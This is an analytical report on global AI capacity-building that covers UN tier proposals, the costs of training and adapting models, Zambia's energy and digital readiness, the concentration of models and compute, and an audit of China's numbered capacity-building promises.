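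To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". He defines this as a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy, international collaboration, and the basic policies and technical conditions for safe experiments. A country with this capacity could test AI in public services, teach officials enough to write sensible rules, improve its data, give skilled people a reason to stay, and contribute usefully to negotiations over standards.

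The definition lists ingredients without amounts, although "irreducible" makes it sound like a measured quantity. Guterres accepts that the size may vary with population, national income and need, but he expects a similar scale everywhere in the early stages. It is hard to see how the same scale could suit both Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, and Ethiopia, with more than a hundred million. His expectation makes more sense if he means a starter kit of one small computing cluster, one team and one national centre. That might cost roughly the same in either country, although Ethiopia would outgrow it almost at once.

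### Using, adapting or training a model

The three kinds of skill correspond to three ways of getting AI, and the costs differ enormously.

The simplest way to use AI is through a hosted model, which a company runs in its own data centre and customers reach over the internet. A clinic that uses one needs a device, a connection, a way to pay and staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The clinic can start the same day, but it has to keep paying to use the service. Its data may also leave the country, and the company sets the price and can withdraw the model.

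An open-weight model gives the user more control but also more work. The model's size determines what machine it needs. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, but the model loses some quality. Even with the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which requires a server with several expensive AI chips. Somebody also has to secure, update and repair the machine.

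Adapting such a model usually means fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on local examples. A rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take the 8-billion-parameter model again and suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 57 years, or half a million hours, to do this training, so developers run thousands of chips at once. The same chip could fine-tune the finished model on ten million tokens in about twenty minutes. If the chip rented for $3 an hour, the training would cost $1.5 million and the fine-tuning $1. Training a model a hundred times as large on the same text would cost $150 million.

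The $3 is an assumption, and these sums leave out salaries, failed runs and data collection. Data is likely to be the expensive part of fine-tuning. Ten million tokens is roughly 75 long novels in English. For a language with little digital text, people have to find, record or write the material and then check it.

Cost rises most sharply between adapting a model and training a large one, but the skill required rises most sharply earlier, when a country moves from using someone else's service to running a model itself. A poor country can probably afford the computing for fine-tuning long before it has enough people to do it well and keep the resulting model working.

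### What the Scientific Panel found

The Scientific Panel came to a similar view in a brief on capacity-building in November 2026, shortly before an AI safety summit in Barbados. Its central finding was that building the most advanced models is only one route to AI capacity. Countries can also use existing systems, or run and adapt open ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, according to UN News (2026), so Wang Jian, who spoke at the May meeting, does not represent China on the panel.

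The panel judged that the effect of the most advanced models on whole economies is still uncertain. Applications designed for specific tasks, by contrast, have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. This is a good reason for a poor country to begin with a narrow problem, but a weaker reason to ignore the most advanced models, because evidence about whole economies takes years to gather and the models change in the meantime.

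The panel went further than Guterres on data, finding that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI but currently attract the least money. A good collection of recorded Bemba speech, for example, would serve both a farming service and a clinic, and would still be useful after both had switched AI models, whereas chips wear out or become outdated. The panel also found that adaptation can succeed at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data, Xinhua reported.

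AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages than in English. In some low-resource languages, people can also get round a model's safety protections more easily. A model trained to refuse a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language that made up little of its training data. These gaps complicate the panel's own suggestion that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing narrower systems or adapting open-weight ones. A tool that only recognises crop disease does avoid many of those risks, but a general chatbot fine-tuned for a small language could be less safe than the English original.

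As a remedy, the panel recommends testing. Native speakers help write an evaluation set, a collection of questions and tasks with known good answers, and the government or a university then checks how each system performs on it. This costs far less than a data centre, and a country can do it even if it uses only foreign models. It also lets a ministry compare suppliers, Chinese or American, using test results rather than marketing material.

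The panel warned that compute, models and training numbers tell "only part of the story", in the words of the UN Innovation Network. Such counts are popular because organisers can produce them on the day. But a count of trainees doesn't show whether they learned anything, used it at work or took a job abroad, and a count of chips doesn't show whether there is power to run them or whether local researchers can get time on them. Better evidence would be a service that people still use two years later, or a model's score in a local language before and after the work.

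### Why the meeting was about engineers

Much of the difference between a tier 0 country and a tier 2 country is ordinary engineering. Somebody has to build the power lines, lay the fibre, cool the servers and repair all of it. If the only person qualified to fix a server lives on another continent, a small fault can close a service for weeks. Local engineers also understand the problem the AI is meant to help with, such as where a town's water network leaks and which of its records are wrong. This is the practical case for investing in local engineers and technicians, which Milambo requested at the May 2026 meeting.

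Gong Ke had made the case for engineers to the Group of Friends a year earlier. He is a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO) and directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. He said that Africa's social and economic gap stems from a digital gap, which in turn stems from "a capacity gap", as quoted by Zhang (2025) in *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment*. As an example of how to close the capacity gap, he described a WFEO programme that had run its first pilot in Kenya that March, a five-day course for working engineers on using AI in their work. He said the engineers wanted more such training, and that WFEO aimed to reach over 100,000 engineers in Africa within ten years.

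Gong described the principle as "teaching people how to fish", according to WFEO (2025). Local institutions are to run the courses in response to demand. Government-authorised certificates give engineers a reason to enrol, and what WFEO calls a reasonable fee helps keep the courses going. Charging a fee is sensible because donor projects usually stop when the donor's funding ends, but it could shut out engineers whose employers won't pay.

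Reaching the target of 100,000 engineers in a decade means training 10,000 a year. In classes of fifty, that is two hundred courses a year, or about four starting every week. Universities and engineering bodies across the continent could run these between them if they adopted the course as their own, but a federation could not do it by sending out its own teachers. Gong himself asked for more help from the ITU and industry.

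One pilot course is very little evidence either way. Satisfied participants are a good sign, but Gong's account came from the organisers' side, and it described demand for the course without saying what the engineers did differently afterwards. Five days may be enough for a civil engineer to learn which AI tools are useful and when to distrust them, which is adoption in the UN's terms, but it is too short to learn to run a data centre or adapt a model. Gong gave a talk that same week called "AI for Engineering & Engineering for AI". As he described it, the Kenyan course covered AI for engineering, but Milambo's technicians would also need to learn engineering for AI.

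### Where Zambia stands

Zambia belongs at the bottom of tier 1. It has a strategy, some early uses of AI and a prominent role in international discussions, but its electricity and digital skills are closer to tier 0.

In 2023, 51 per cent of Zambia's population had access to electricity, but in rural areas the figure was under 20 per cent, according to World Bank figures cited in *Electrification Alone Will Not End Energy Poverty* (Chimuka, 2026). Supply is unreliable even for those who are connected. Hydropower provides about 80 per cent of Zambia's electricity, and drought has caused some of the worst blackouts in the country's recent history, according to ITU's *Digital innovation profile* (2026). A data centre in Lusaka can operate while villages have no power, but it needs expensive backup to get through long power cuts.

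The government's plans for fixing this differ. The Government of Zambia's *National Energy Compact for Zambia* aims for electricity for everyone by 2030, while the Presidential Delivery Unit's *Energy Resilience* gives a target of 66 per cent by the same year. The lower target is much easier to believe, since access starts from 51 per cent. According to the Global Renewables Centre's *Zambia Energy Compact*, the compact also commits Zambia to raising the share of renewable sources other than hydropower from about 3 per cent to 33 per cent. This may matter more for AI, because solar power does not fail in a drought.

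In Zambia, mobile networks of at least 4G standard reach 91.2 per cent of the population, but only 33 per cent of people use the internet, according to ITU. New masts would therefore not help most of those who are offline. About 63 per cent of people own a mobile phone, and a basic fixed broadband package costs 12.6 per cent of national income per person. In a 2022 survey, only 11.5 per cent of people could use a desktop computer. That figure probably understates Zambians' digital skills, because nearly all internet users there go online by phone, but office software and most technical work still need a computer.

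Zambia has several data centres, including one from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and one from Paratus, an African network operator. They can support online banking, shopping and teaching, but ITU judged the country's capacity too limited for advanced cloud computing or large-scale data analysis. In May 2026 the government's digital agency, the Smart Zambia Institute, signed a memorandum with Huawei to develop a National AI Data Centre and train 5,000 technology professionals by 2028, according to *SMART Zambia and Huawei Launch AI Data Centre Initiative* (Wolfenden, 2026). The centre doesn't yet count towards Zambia's tier, because a memorandum is only an agreement to work on something.

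Local capacity matters more in Zambia than it would elsewhere because the Data Protection Act has strict rules on keeping data in the country. A hospital might not be legally allowed to send patients' records to a model hosted abroad. It could instead run a model on machines in Zambia, but local data storage is expensive, according to the companies and officials ITU consulted. The law protects privacy and gives local data centres customers, but it may also rule out the cheapest way to start using AI in the services where Zambia hopes to use it.

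Employers and officials told ITU that Zambia has too few people with the technical training to drive innovation, and that universities have not yet fully built digital skills into their courses. According to Xinhua's *Huawei launches program to boost Zambia's AI capacity in public services* (2026), Huawei and the Smart Zambia Institute began a programme in November 2026 to train officials in subjects including large language models, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The programme teaches skills for adopting AI and, in part, deploying it, which is the right level for a country in Zambia's position.

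The strongest argument for placing Zambia in tier 1 is its National AI Strategy, which the government launched in November 2024. It focuses on sectors including farming, health, education and mining, and gives oversight to a National AI Council with working groups for each sector. The strategy also describes the country's weaknesses. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) lists limited infrastructure, too few specialists, fragmented data and no dedicated framework for governing AI. The OECD publication also mentions early uses of AI in health care and mining, which fit the description of an "AI experimenter".

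Nyakundi and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Zambia's National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, considered the strategy's division of responsibilities a reasonable basis for accountable use of AI, but criticised the drafting for giving marginalised groups too little voice. This is a practical problem as well as a matter of fairness, because the people the drafters heard from least are likely to include many without electricity or an internet connection.

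The strategy creates no legal duties. A bill to extend the Data Protection Act to AI was expected but had not reached parliament by July 2026, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system* (2026). The strategy expires at the end of 2026, barely two years after its launch. To prepare the next one, Zambia is testing a revised UNESCO method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. At a consultation on the method in Lusaka in June 2026, UNESCO's Abdul Lamin warned that having a strategy "should not be mistaken for institutional readiness", according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026).

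Zambia would reach tier 2 once the AI data centre, or something like it, was running on reliable power and a few public services had used AI long enough to show results. More training would help with both. But Gong's chain of causes, which starts with a shortage of capacity, only partly fits Zambia, because engineers who have taken a five-day course still need reliable power to use what they learned.

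## Is AI becoming "a game" for rich countries?

Fu's warning in May 2026, which repeated a line of Xi's, is too vague to call true or false. It could refer to four measurable things, and the answers differ: who builds the leading models, who has the compute, who uses AI, and who takes part in making the rules. Two countries, one of them China, dominate model building and the supply of compute. Use has spread much further. Microsoft's figures imply that about two-thirds of the people who use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, live in the Global South.

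### Who builds the leading models

Most counts of leading models come from a database that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles by hand. Its staff include a model if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses a copy of the database from 12 February 2026. American institutions contributed to 50 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, Chinese ones to 30 and South Korean ones to 5. Institutions in Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom contributed to one each.

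The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave higher numbers for the same year in its first report that July: 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and 13 for the rest of the world. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, which probably explains most of the difference. On either count, the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the models. But the database favours famous models and would be unlikely to include a good speech recogniser for Bemba, so these counts measure which countries lead rather than which can build AI models at all.

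"Rich countries" describes this group badly. All of Europe produced two notable models in 2025, fewer than half as many as South Korea, and Germany and Switzerland are absent from the list, as is Zambia. China's income per person is far below Germany's, yet China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Fu's other phrase, "the wealthy", fits better, because the concentration is mostly in companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models, and only one of the 95 came from academia alone.

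### Has China caught up with the United States?

In a report on the May meeting for Chinese state media, Zhang cited the AI Index's finding that American and Chinese systems had "effectively closed the performance gap". The two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 per cent, according to Business Today (2026).

That percentage is harder to interpret than it looks. It seems to come from Arena scores, which Rogelberg (2026) describes as a measure of how language models perform relative to one another. People see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and each vote moves the ratings. If the top model has a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the standard formula for such ratings turns 40 points into an expected share of the votes:

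1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. This small lead supports the Index's conclusion for ordinary conversation. It supports it less for long technical jobs that a model carries out by itself, because people voting on short answers rarely test those.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older range probably comes from exam-style tests, where a score is the share of correct answers, so the two figures are not on the same scale. The gap shrank a great deal, but these figures can't be used to calculate by how much.

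Later releases have made "effectively closed" too strong. In December 2026 the best publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led them at the start of that month, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

How much a few months matter depends on the job. A ministry that wants to translate health leaflets would hardly notice, but a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models might notice quickly. According to the Scientific Panel, in April 2026 developers gave only selected organisations access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. The panel expects national security concerns to keep limiting access to the most powerful systems. A poor country's central bank could have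 the money for such a model and still not be given access.

### Who has the compute

The claim is strongest for computing power. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent, according to the Scientific Panel. Those other countries are home to nearly four-fifths of humanity and include Japan and all of Europe, so the poorest countries' share must be close to zero.

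That figure covers only known clusters. Companies and governments don't announce every cluster, and China has reasons to be discreet about its own. The figure also counts clusters by location, though an American company may own a cluster in the Gulf and a foreign start-up can rent machines in Virginia. These limitations are unlikely to overturn the finding of a five-to-one ratio between the top two countries and a small share for the rest.

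The press more often cites counts of data centres, which are much less useful. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, using 2025 data from the directory Cloudscene. China is behind Britain on that list, although it has far more AI computing power. Stanford HAI warns that the counts ignore size and capacity, so a building full of ordinary web servers counts the same as a campus with a hundred thousand AI chips. Still, it is striking that the Netherlands has almost twice as many data centres as India.

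Stanford HAI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equal to about 17.1 million H100s, which are widely used chips from the American company Nvidia, and that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The estimate draws on company revenues and analysts' reports, so it is more reliable for the trend than for the exact number. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print them. China is second in the world in compute but controls neither step and still depends on other countries for the best hardware. This dependence is one reason its diplomats talk so much about open access.

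Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined total of up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, based on adding the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed in February equals about a day and a half of that spending, though some of the spending is on warehouses and other things that have little to do with AI. In July, he said that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment, according to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026).

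Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in the AI Index's latest figures, The Next Web reports. This 23-to-1 ratio probably overstates the difference in total investment, because it excludes state money, which is important in China.

AI spending also affects people who have never used AI, because data centres and phones both need memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, and makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

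This is a forecast, and second-hand phones will make up part of the shortfall. But if it is roughly right, it supports Fu's complaint better than any count of supercomputers. Most people in poor countries get online with a cheap phone, and rich countries' demand for AI would price some of them out of the device they need to use AI.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft has the broadest figures on use, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 that share was 18.8 per cent worldwide, 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft released the figures, which cover 147 economies, on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

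Microsoft sells AI software and rents out data centres, so it gains when governments worry about falling behind. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) bases its estimates on anonymised data from the company's own products, adjusted for the devices people use, internet access and population. Where most people go online by Android phone, Microsoft collects relatively little data directly, so the estimates depend more on the adjustments. The estimates for the poorest countries are therefore likely to be the least reliable.

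The table shows the latest quarter alongside Microsoft's earlier figures. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
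| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft presents this as a widening divide, and the gap is growing in percentage points. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that, by that measure, use was growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. But the ratio between the North's and the South's adoption rates has barely changed. It fell slightly in the latest quarter, because the South's rate grew by 5.2 per cent of its earlier level and the North's by 4.7 per cent. When a technology spreads at the same relative pace everywhere, the gap in points grows until the leaders run out of new users. These figures are consistent with the South catching up late or never catching up.

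The same averages imply that roughly two-thirds of AI users live in the South. They combine to give 18.8 per cent only if the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. A fifth of the North's 28.8 per cent is about 6 points, so the remaining 13 or so must come from the South. Microsoft must be counting China in the South, since China alone has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people. If China's rate is near the Southern average, the rest of the South still has about half of the world's users.

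Income is also an imperfect predictor of AI use. The United States, where much of the technology comes from, ranked only 21st, at 33 per cent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 73.3 per cent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, the figure for the previous quarter.

AI use has grown fast in several middle-income countries. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 36 per cent in Thailand, 30 per cent in Turkey and 25 per cent in Vietnam, according to Microsoft, which attributes much of the growth to models that handle Asian languages better. This is good evidence that AI use is growing in the South. But Thailand's share rose from about 9 per cent to 12.4 per cent, a gain of some 3 percentage points, and the United Kingdom gained as much between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.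 No African country is among the fifteen with the fastest growth in Microsoft's data.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, finds a closer link with income in its own records. A country with 1 per cent higher income per person has about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per working-age person. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) describes use as "persistently uneven" between countries but increasingly even between American states. The figures cover only the customers of one company, which doesn't serve every country and is used mostly by programmers and office workers, so they may exaggerate the link for AI in general. The correlation also does not establish which of the things that come with income, such as schooling, office jobs or good internet connections, causes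 the higher use.

Internet access accounts for a good part of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft puts internet use at 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing its AI figures for the same quarter by those shares gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South, which reduces the North's advantage from 79 per cent to about 30 per cent. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft's estimates already factor in internet access, but it suggests that cheaper data plans would increase AI use in the poorest countries more than a new AI model would.

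ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) reports that 2.2 billion people, about 27 per cent of humanity, are offline. According to UN News, Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that one-third were, which overstates the share. In high-income countries 94 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, according to Giga, a UN project to connect schools.

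The quality of internet access also differs between rich and poor countries. 5G networks cover 84 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones, and people in rich countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*. A text chatbot needs very little data, so a slow connection doesn't hinder it much, but voice, video and systems that read many documents at a time need much more.

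### Who takes part in making the rules

This was Fu's actual complaint. The most cited figure comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It found that 118 countries, about 61 per cent of the UN's members and mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The Scientific Panel repeats the figure and adds that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

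UNCTAD's figure of 118 is already somewhat out of date, because it was published before the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state, met in July 2026. On seats alone, the UN's AI bodies don't look limited to rich countries. Eight of the Scientific Panel's 40 members come from African countries, compared with two from the United States and two from China (Wang Jian and Song Haitao).

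But neither body can bind anyone, and taking part in discussions gives a country less power than making decisions. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. Their staff choose the training data, safeguards and release date, and decide who gets access. According to ITU, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" largely set the speed and direction of AI.

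Most governments, including rich ones, are badly placed to push back. The panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that most of their governments lack the technical staff to keep up. Danish and Zambian ministers can both attend a summit on AI safety with no one at home able to test what the companies tell them. Denmark can at least hire someone, and it belongs to the European Union, which can make rules that companies must follow to sell there. For Zambia, the equivalent would be acting with the rest of Africa.

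### What open models and free services change

A country that can't build a leading model can still get a good one. The large AI companies offer free versions of their chatbots, usually with usage limits. Many notable models in 2025 also came with unrestricted open weights. According to Stanford HAI, this was the second most common type of release, after paid online access.

Smaller models are also getting better. The AI Index cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the American institute Ai2. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has nearly 90 times as many parameters, yet Stanford HAI calls the two models' results on several tests comparable. That may be generous, since its own chart for a school mathematics contest appears to put Olmo 3 at 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 at 92.7. But the smaller model, once compressed, needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory, which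 a good desktop computer has. Two years earlier, no machine that a district hospital might own could have run a model near that level.

So open models considerably weaken the claim about rich countries, but they have not removed the dependence. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private, and only four released it as open source, so most users can run and adapt a model but not reproduce it. Nobody outside the company can make the next version either. Companies can also stop publishing weights. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

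Open-weight models also carry a safety risk. The Scientific Panel points out that anyone can retrain one to remove its protections, and that the developer can't see or stop the misuse. It thinks the Global South is especially exposed because it has fewer resources for dealing with the damage. But the developer's lack of control also helps a government that worries about foreign pressure, because no company can switch off a model running on the government's own machines.

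### From access to benefit

These figures don't show that anyone is better off. The Scientific Panel separates the stages: a technology exists, people get access to it, they adopt it in their work, and it spreads between firms and regions. Output and wages change only after that. The process can fail at any stage. A company may pay for an AI service but never reorganise its work around it, or the service may save time that nobody uses for anything else.

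A 2025 trial in Turkey shows that students can have access to AI without benefiting from it. Researchers gave nearly a thousand secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that offered hints did 127 per cent better. When the students later took a test, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI, apparently because they had relied on it instead of learning the material. Both chatbot groups would count equally as users in Microsoft's figures.

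AI also benefits poorer countries where the other systems needed to make use of it are in place. In India, it has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. In Kiribati, AI that monitors fishing boats has helped the government recover about $2 million in fines, according to Karim, a useful sum for a country of its size. The system didn't need a home-grown model or a large data centre.

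### Does AI widen income gaps between countries?

Nobody knows yet whether AI is becoming a game for rich countries, and most confident statements about it are forecasts. The Scientific Panel calls distribution "the unresolved core question" of AI's economics. The arguments that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries are plausible, but researchers have not observed this effect in national incomes.

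One argument is that a few companies control chips, cloud services and the leading models, so firms everywhere pay them and the profits go mainly to the countries where their owners live. A clothing exporter in Bangladesh might raise its output with AI but pay much of the gain to a supplier in California or Hangzhou. Open-weight models limit what suppliers can charge for models but do less to lower chip prices.

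The International Monetary Fund found that AI affects a smaller share of jobs in poorer economies, which are also less ready to use it. A maize farmer is unlikely to lose work to a chatbot, but also has less to gain from one than a lawyer does. In studies of Latin America, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that the affected workers are mostly urban, educated and in formal jobs, so AI could widen gaps within poor countries even if the gap between countries stayed the same.

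There is some historical support for this concern. Anthropic points out that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the combustion engine, brought huge growth and a great divergence in living standards. But those technologies required power stations, factories and roads. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, so AI could spread faster than electricity did, at least among people who already have power.

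On the other side, several studies find that AI narrows differences between workers doing the same task, because the less skilled gain most. If that held across borders, a nurse or junior programmer in Lusaka would gain more from AI than a better-trained one in London. But researchers did most of this work in rich countries, with large firms and in English. The panel doubts that the results apply where most of the world's workers live.

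AI's measured effects on workers differ widely even between rich countries with good statistics, so a forecast for Malawi is largely guesswork. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. Careful estimates of what AI adds to productivity start at under 1 per cent over a decade. In one large survey, the median economist expected AI to add about 1.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth by 2030. Suppose a rich country gained that much every year and a poor one gained half as much. After ten years, the ratio between their incomes would be about 6 per cent larger than without AI. That is a real loss for the poor country, but a modest one compared with existing gaps, where incomes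 in rich countries can be tens of times those in poor ones. The loss would become serious if AI took over most work and the owners of the machines kept the proceeds. Economists have modelled this possibility but can't yet reliably estimate its probability.

Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, argued in July 2026 that "the divergence is not yet locked in" because governments are still writing the rules for AI. Those rules may affect incomes less than electricity, schooling and phone prices do. Settling this would require data on wages and output from the countries with the least AI. Few of their statistical offices collect such data on AI, and the companies that sell AI own the detailed records of who uses it and for what.

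## What has China delivered so far?

China has given short courses to probably a few hundred foreign officials and set up an AI weather-warning system in several countries. Its companies have contributed more than its government, by publishing open-weight models that anyone can download. Most of the government's promises have no number or date, so nobody can check them. The main exception that has come due so far is a promise of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. By then the foreign ministry had held three in its own series.

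### Four initiatives and one deadline

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 as a statement of principles on safety, sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) calls for making AI technologies available "under open-source terms" and for assistance to developing countries, but it sets no tasks for China itself.

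In September 2024, foreign minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at the New York meeting where he also proposed the Group of Friends. A blog post, *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), reproduces the plan's ten actions in full. In eight, China is only "ready to" do something, such as set up joint laboratories or develop language data. In the other two, the Chinese government "will" train people, and one of these contains the plan's only number, a promise of "10 AI workshops and seminars", mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Wang made the same promise in his speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024).

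In July 2025 China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which has thirteen points and addresses all countries. The twelfth point, on capacity-building, encourages "leading countries in AI" to work with others on infrastructure, run training, and hold "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which sound like trade fairs. China is one of the leading countries, but it did not commit to holding any of these.

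Premier Li Qiang presented the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at the UN that September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) divides it into five "campaigns", on public well-being, technological advancement, industrial application, cultural prosperity and talent. Fu repeated the five headings almost word for word in May 2026. The initiative has no targets, but in *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting* (2025), Li promised a funding programme for digital capacity-building within five years, without giving an amount.

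The numbered promises are therefore few, and most came in speeches and regional agreements outside these four documents.

| Announced | Promise | Deadline | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20 digital projects in Africa | 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2024 | 10 AI workshops and seminars | End of 2025 | Three in the foreign ministry's series; other courses may count |
| July 2026 | 5,000 training places for developing countries | 2031 | Too early to judge |
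| July 2026 | AI application centres with six regional and other groupings | 2031 | China had already proposed one of the six in 2025 |
| July 2026 | An AI weather-warning system in 30 countries | 2031 | In seven countries by April 2026, with cloud-based use in more than 40 |

The African projects come from the Beijing Action Plan that China and African governments agreed in September 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity*, a log of Chinese AI diplomacy.

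On a strict count, China held only three of its ten promised workshops. The foreign ministry called its October 2025 workshop the third, and Fu still counted three in May 2026. The true count may be two, because the plan describes the ten as "building on" a workshop that had already taken place. But "workshops and seminars" is a loose phrase, and other Chinese bodies also teach foreigners about AI. In June 2025, for example, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, worked with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, to train participants from several countries (China Daily, 2025). If courses of that kind count, China could have reached ten. It does not appear to have published a list, so it is unclear whether it kept the promise.

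### The promises of July 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) said in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over the next five years, or 1,000 a year. The foreign ministry's workshops brought in nearly 200 people over about twenty months, or some 120 a year, so the new target is a real increase even if counting other ministries' courses would double that figure.

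Xi's promise of 5,000 places is still small for the whole developing world. Huawei has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru, and its memorandum with Zambia alone covers 5,000. A company's course is likely to centre on its own products. Xi did not say how long his courses would be or what they would teach, so a one-day seminar and a year's degree would each count as one place.

The weather target is ambiguous. Xi promised to "enable 30 countries" to use MAZU, an early-warning system from China's meteorological agency that uses AI to help forecast storms, floods and other hazards. According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University review (Yao et al., 2026), China had deployed MAZU in seven countries by April 2026, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and it supported cloud-based applications in more than 40. If use through the cloud counts, China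 had met the target three months before Xi set it. If he meant full deployment, China still has to deploy it in 23 more countries. Full deployment would help those countries far more, since a warning system needs local weather data and someone to pass the warnings on.

Xi's centres would link China with the African Union, the Arab League, the regional blocs of Southeast Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean, the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic body of mostly Asian states. Chinese officials had already suggested the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's centre in Tianjin in May 2025, and Xi proposed it again at the organisation's summit that autumn, according to Lingua Sinica. The three announcements therefore concern one centre.

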